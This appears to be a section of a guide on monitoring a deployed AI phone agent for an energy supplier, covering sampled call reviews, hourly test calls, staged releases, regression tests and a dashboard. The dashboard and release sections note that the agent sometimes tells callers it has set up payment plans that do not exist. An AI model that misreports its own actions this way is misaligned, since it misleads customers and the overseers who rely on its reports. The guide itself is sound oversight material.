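A fault that affects one call in 1,000 affects ten calls in a week of 10,000. If all ten are about payment plans, a random sample of 200 calls has an 18 percent chance of including at least one. Drawing 50 payment-plan calls raises that chance to 74 percent. If the fault could occur in any type of call, the supplier needs software checks that cover every call.

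#### A weekly plan

Suppose the supplier's reviewers can handle 300 calls a week. It could divide them like this:

| Calls | Reviews per week | How to choose them |
|---|---:|---|
| Suspected severe failures | 60 | All of them, within a day |
| Passed by the judge | 160 | 40 at random from each call type |
| Flagged by the judge | 40 | 10 at random from each call type |
| Complaints, repeat callers and newly found groups | 40 | Whatever looks most suspicious |

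The two random samples still provide 50 calls of each type, but the supplier now has to weight passed and flagged calls separately. In the alarm week, each of the 40 passed payment-plan calls represents about nine calls, and each of the ten flagged ones represents about five. The calls that reviewers picked for looking suspicious can't be used to estimate the failure rate, because they weren't chosen at random.

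If there are more than 60 suspected severe failures, the supplier should make time for the extra ones by reviewing fewer calls from the last group, and then fewer flagged calls. It should cut passed calls last, since they show what the judge misses.

### Test calls with known answers

The supplier could also have software call its agent every hour as a test customer, ask for a payment plan of £15 a month, and check whether the account shows that plan. Because the right answer is known, this check doesn't depend on the judge. Meyer and colleagues similarly checked their simulated bank calls against rows from the bank's database.

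A single failed test call is weak evidence of a fault. If the agent normally succeeds on 95 percent of test calls, an hourly test will fail about once a day. The software should therefore repeat a failed test twice and raise an urgent alarm only if all three fail, which would happen by chance about once a year. This rule would usually miss an intermittent fault, so the supplier should also plot the number of failed tests on a control chart.

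The test can also be faulty. In their later study of a simulated utility, Meyer and colleagues excluded 402 of 4,200 calls because of faults in the benchmark. Before rolling back an update, someone should check that the test caller said the right thing and its account was in the right state.

### Releasing new versions in stages

Before a new version talks to customers, the supplier can test it on simulated ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank does this for text agents that handle questions about bank cards. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst of four versions already in use but swapped the middle two. The simulated customers were also too wordy, as 15 percent wrote at least 200 words, compared with 0.1 percent of real customers.

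Nubank used more than 16,000 simulated conversations to choose a replacement model. In a live comparison, the new model raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a human by 8.8 percentage points, with no clear change in satisfaction. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator, but the live result is good evidence that simulation can help select a better agent. However, the simulator generates simulated replies from the systems that change customers' accounts, so it would miss a fault that stops the real account system from saving a payment plan.

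The supplier could also run the new version in the background on real inputs without letting it act. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a study of software for robots, 40 percent of the detected faults appeared only at this stage. Phone calls are harder to test this way because the caller hears only the old version, so their replies no longer fit once the new version would have said something different.

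*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* explains that Nubank starts a new version of an agent on 1 to 5 percent of live traffic and watches satisfaction, errors and transfers to humans. For the energy supplier, 1 percent of traffic is 100 calls a week, and only four of those are about payment plans. If all four failed, the judge would probably flag one or two, which is too few to prove much.

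Checking the accounts would settle it much sooner. If the new agent says it has set up three plans and none of them exists, this is very unlikely to be chance, since only about 7 percent of such claims are normally false. To catch partial faults, the supplier should send the new version a larger share of payment-plan calls and wait until it has handled enough calls of every important type. The supplier should also decide in advance which results will make it return to the old version.

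#### Turning failures into permanent tests

Suppose reviewers check the 48 flagged payment-plan calls and find that a recent update fails to save a new plan if an old one is still open. The hourly test missed this because its test account had no old plan. After fixing the fault, the supplier should add a test account with an open plan and run the test on that account before every release.

Testing only an exact copy of the failed call isn't enough, because a developer might fix only that case. *ProbeAgent* (2026) creates new tests that change the context but keep the condition thought to have caused the failure. The supplier could vary the amount, the language and the caller's wording while keeping an old plan open in every test. If the agent succeeds on some of these tests, the explanation for the failure may be incomplete.

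If the collection grows by three confirmed failures a week, with five variations each and three runs per variation, each release would need 2,340 test calls after a year. The supplier can run the severe cases for every release and rotate the others, giving priority to the slices that an update is most likely to affect.

### A one-page dashboard

In 2025, the US standards agency NIST held workshops on monitoring AI systems after release. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, report that participants wanted performance baselines and thresholds for action. One said that people ignore uncertainty in monitoring results, and another that it was unclear what the plan was after detecting an anomaly. The supplier's dashboard should therefore show what each number covers, how uncertain it is, and who does what when it changes. In the week of the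 payment-plan alarm, it might look like this:

| Figure | This week | Denominator | Uncertainty or limit | Owner | Response |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed severe failures | 0 | 60 suspected calls, all reviewed | Cases nobody suspected may exist | Head of customer service | Any case: carry out the agreed response at once |
| Flagged payment-plan calls | 48 | 400 payment-plan calls | Upper limit 38 | Payment-plan manager | Same day: check the data, review 20 flagged calls, roll back if confirmed |
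| Plans confirmed to callers but missing or wrong | 86 | 297 checked claims, plus 3 unresolved | 29–30% | Billing manager | Correct every account before the first payment |
| Estimated failure rate | 8.1% | 10,000 scored calls | About ±4 points, or ±2 over four weeks | Quality manager | Four-week rate above 10%: pause new releases |
| Pass rate with a fixed mix of calls | 93.8% | 10,000 scored calls | Usually 93.3–94.7% | Quality manager | Outside this range: check every slice |
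| Failures among passed calls | 16 | 160 reviewed passed calls | CUSUM limit | Quality manager | Above the limit: retest the judge and review the rubric |
| Calls without a score | 1,400 | 11,400 incoming calls | Exact if it matches the network's log | Phone systems manager | Unusual rise: find where the calls ended |
| Repeat contacts within seven days | 640 | 8,000 calls that ended normally | A week late; misses people who gave up | Head of customer service | Unusual rise: review the linked calls |
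| Failed test calls | 9 | 168 scheduled calls | Upper limit 17 | Engineering manager | Three in a row: check the test, then roll back |

The table shows one slice, but any other slice that passes its limit should appear automatically, with the same details. For most alarms, the owner should check the data first, because a change in the judge or a missing log can look like a change in the agent. Suspected severe failures are an exception, since a caller may be in danger while someone checks.

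The managers responsible for the agent shouldn't be able to change the limits by themselves, or they could silence an inconvenient alarm. The supplier should also record what each investigation found. If nine out of ten alarms from a slice are false, its limits are probably too tight. If customers keep reporting faults before an alarm goes off, the supplier may need tighter limits, different slices or a better judge.
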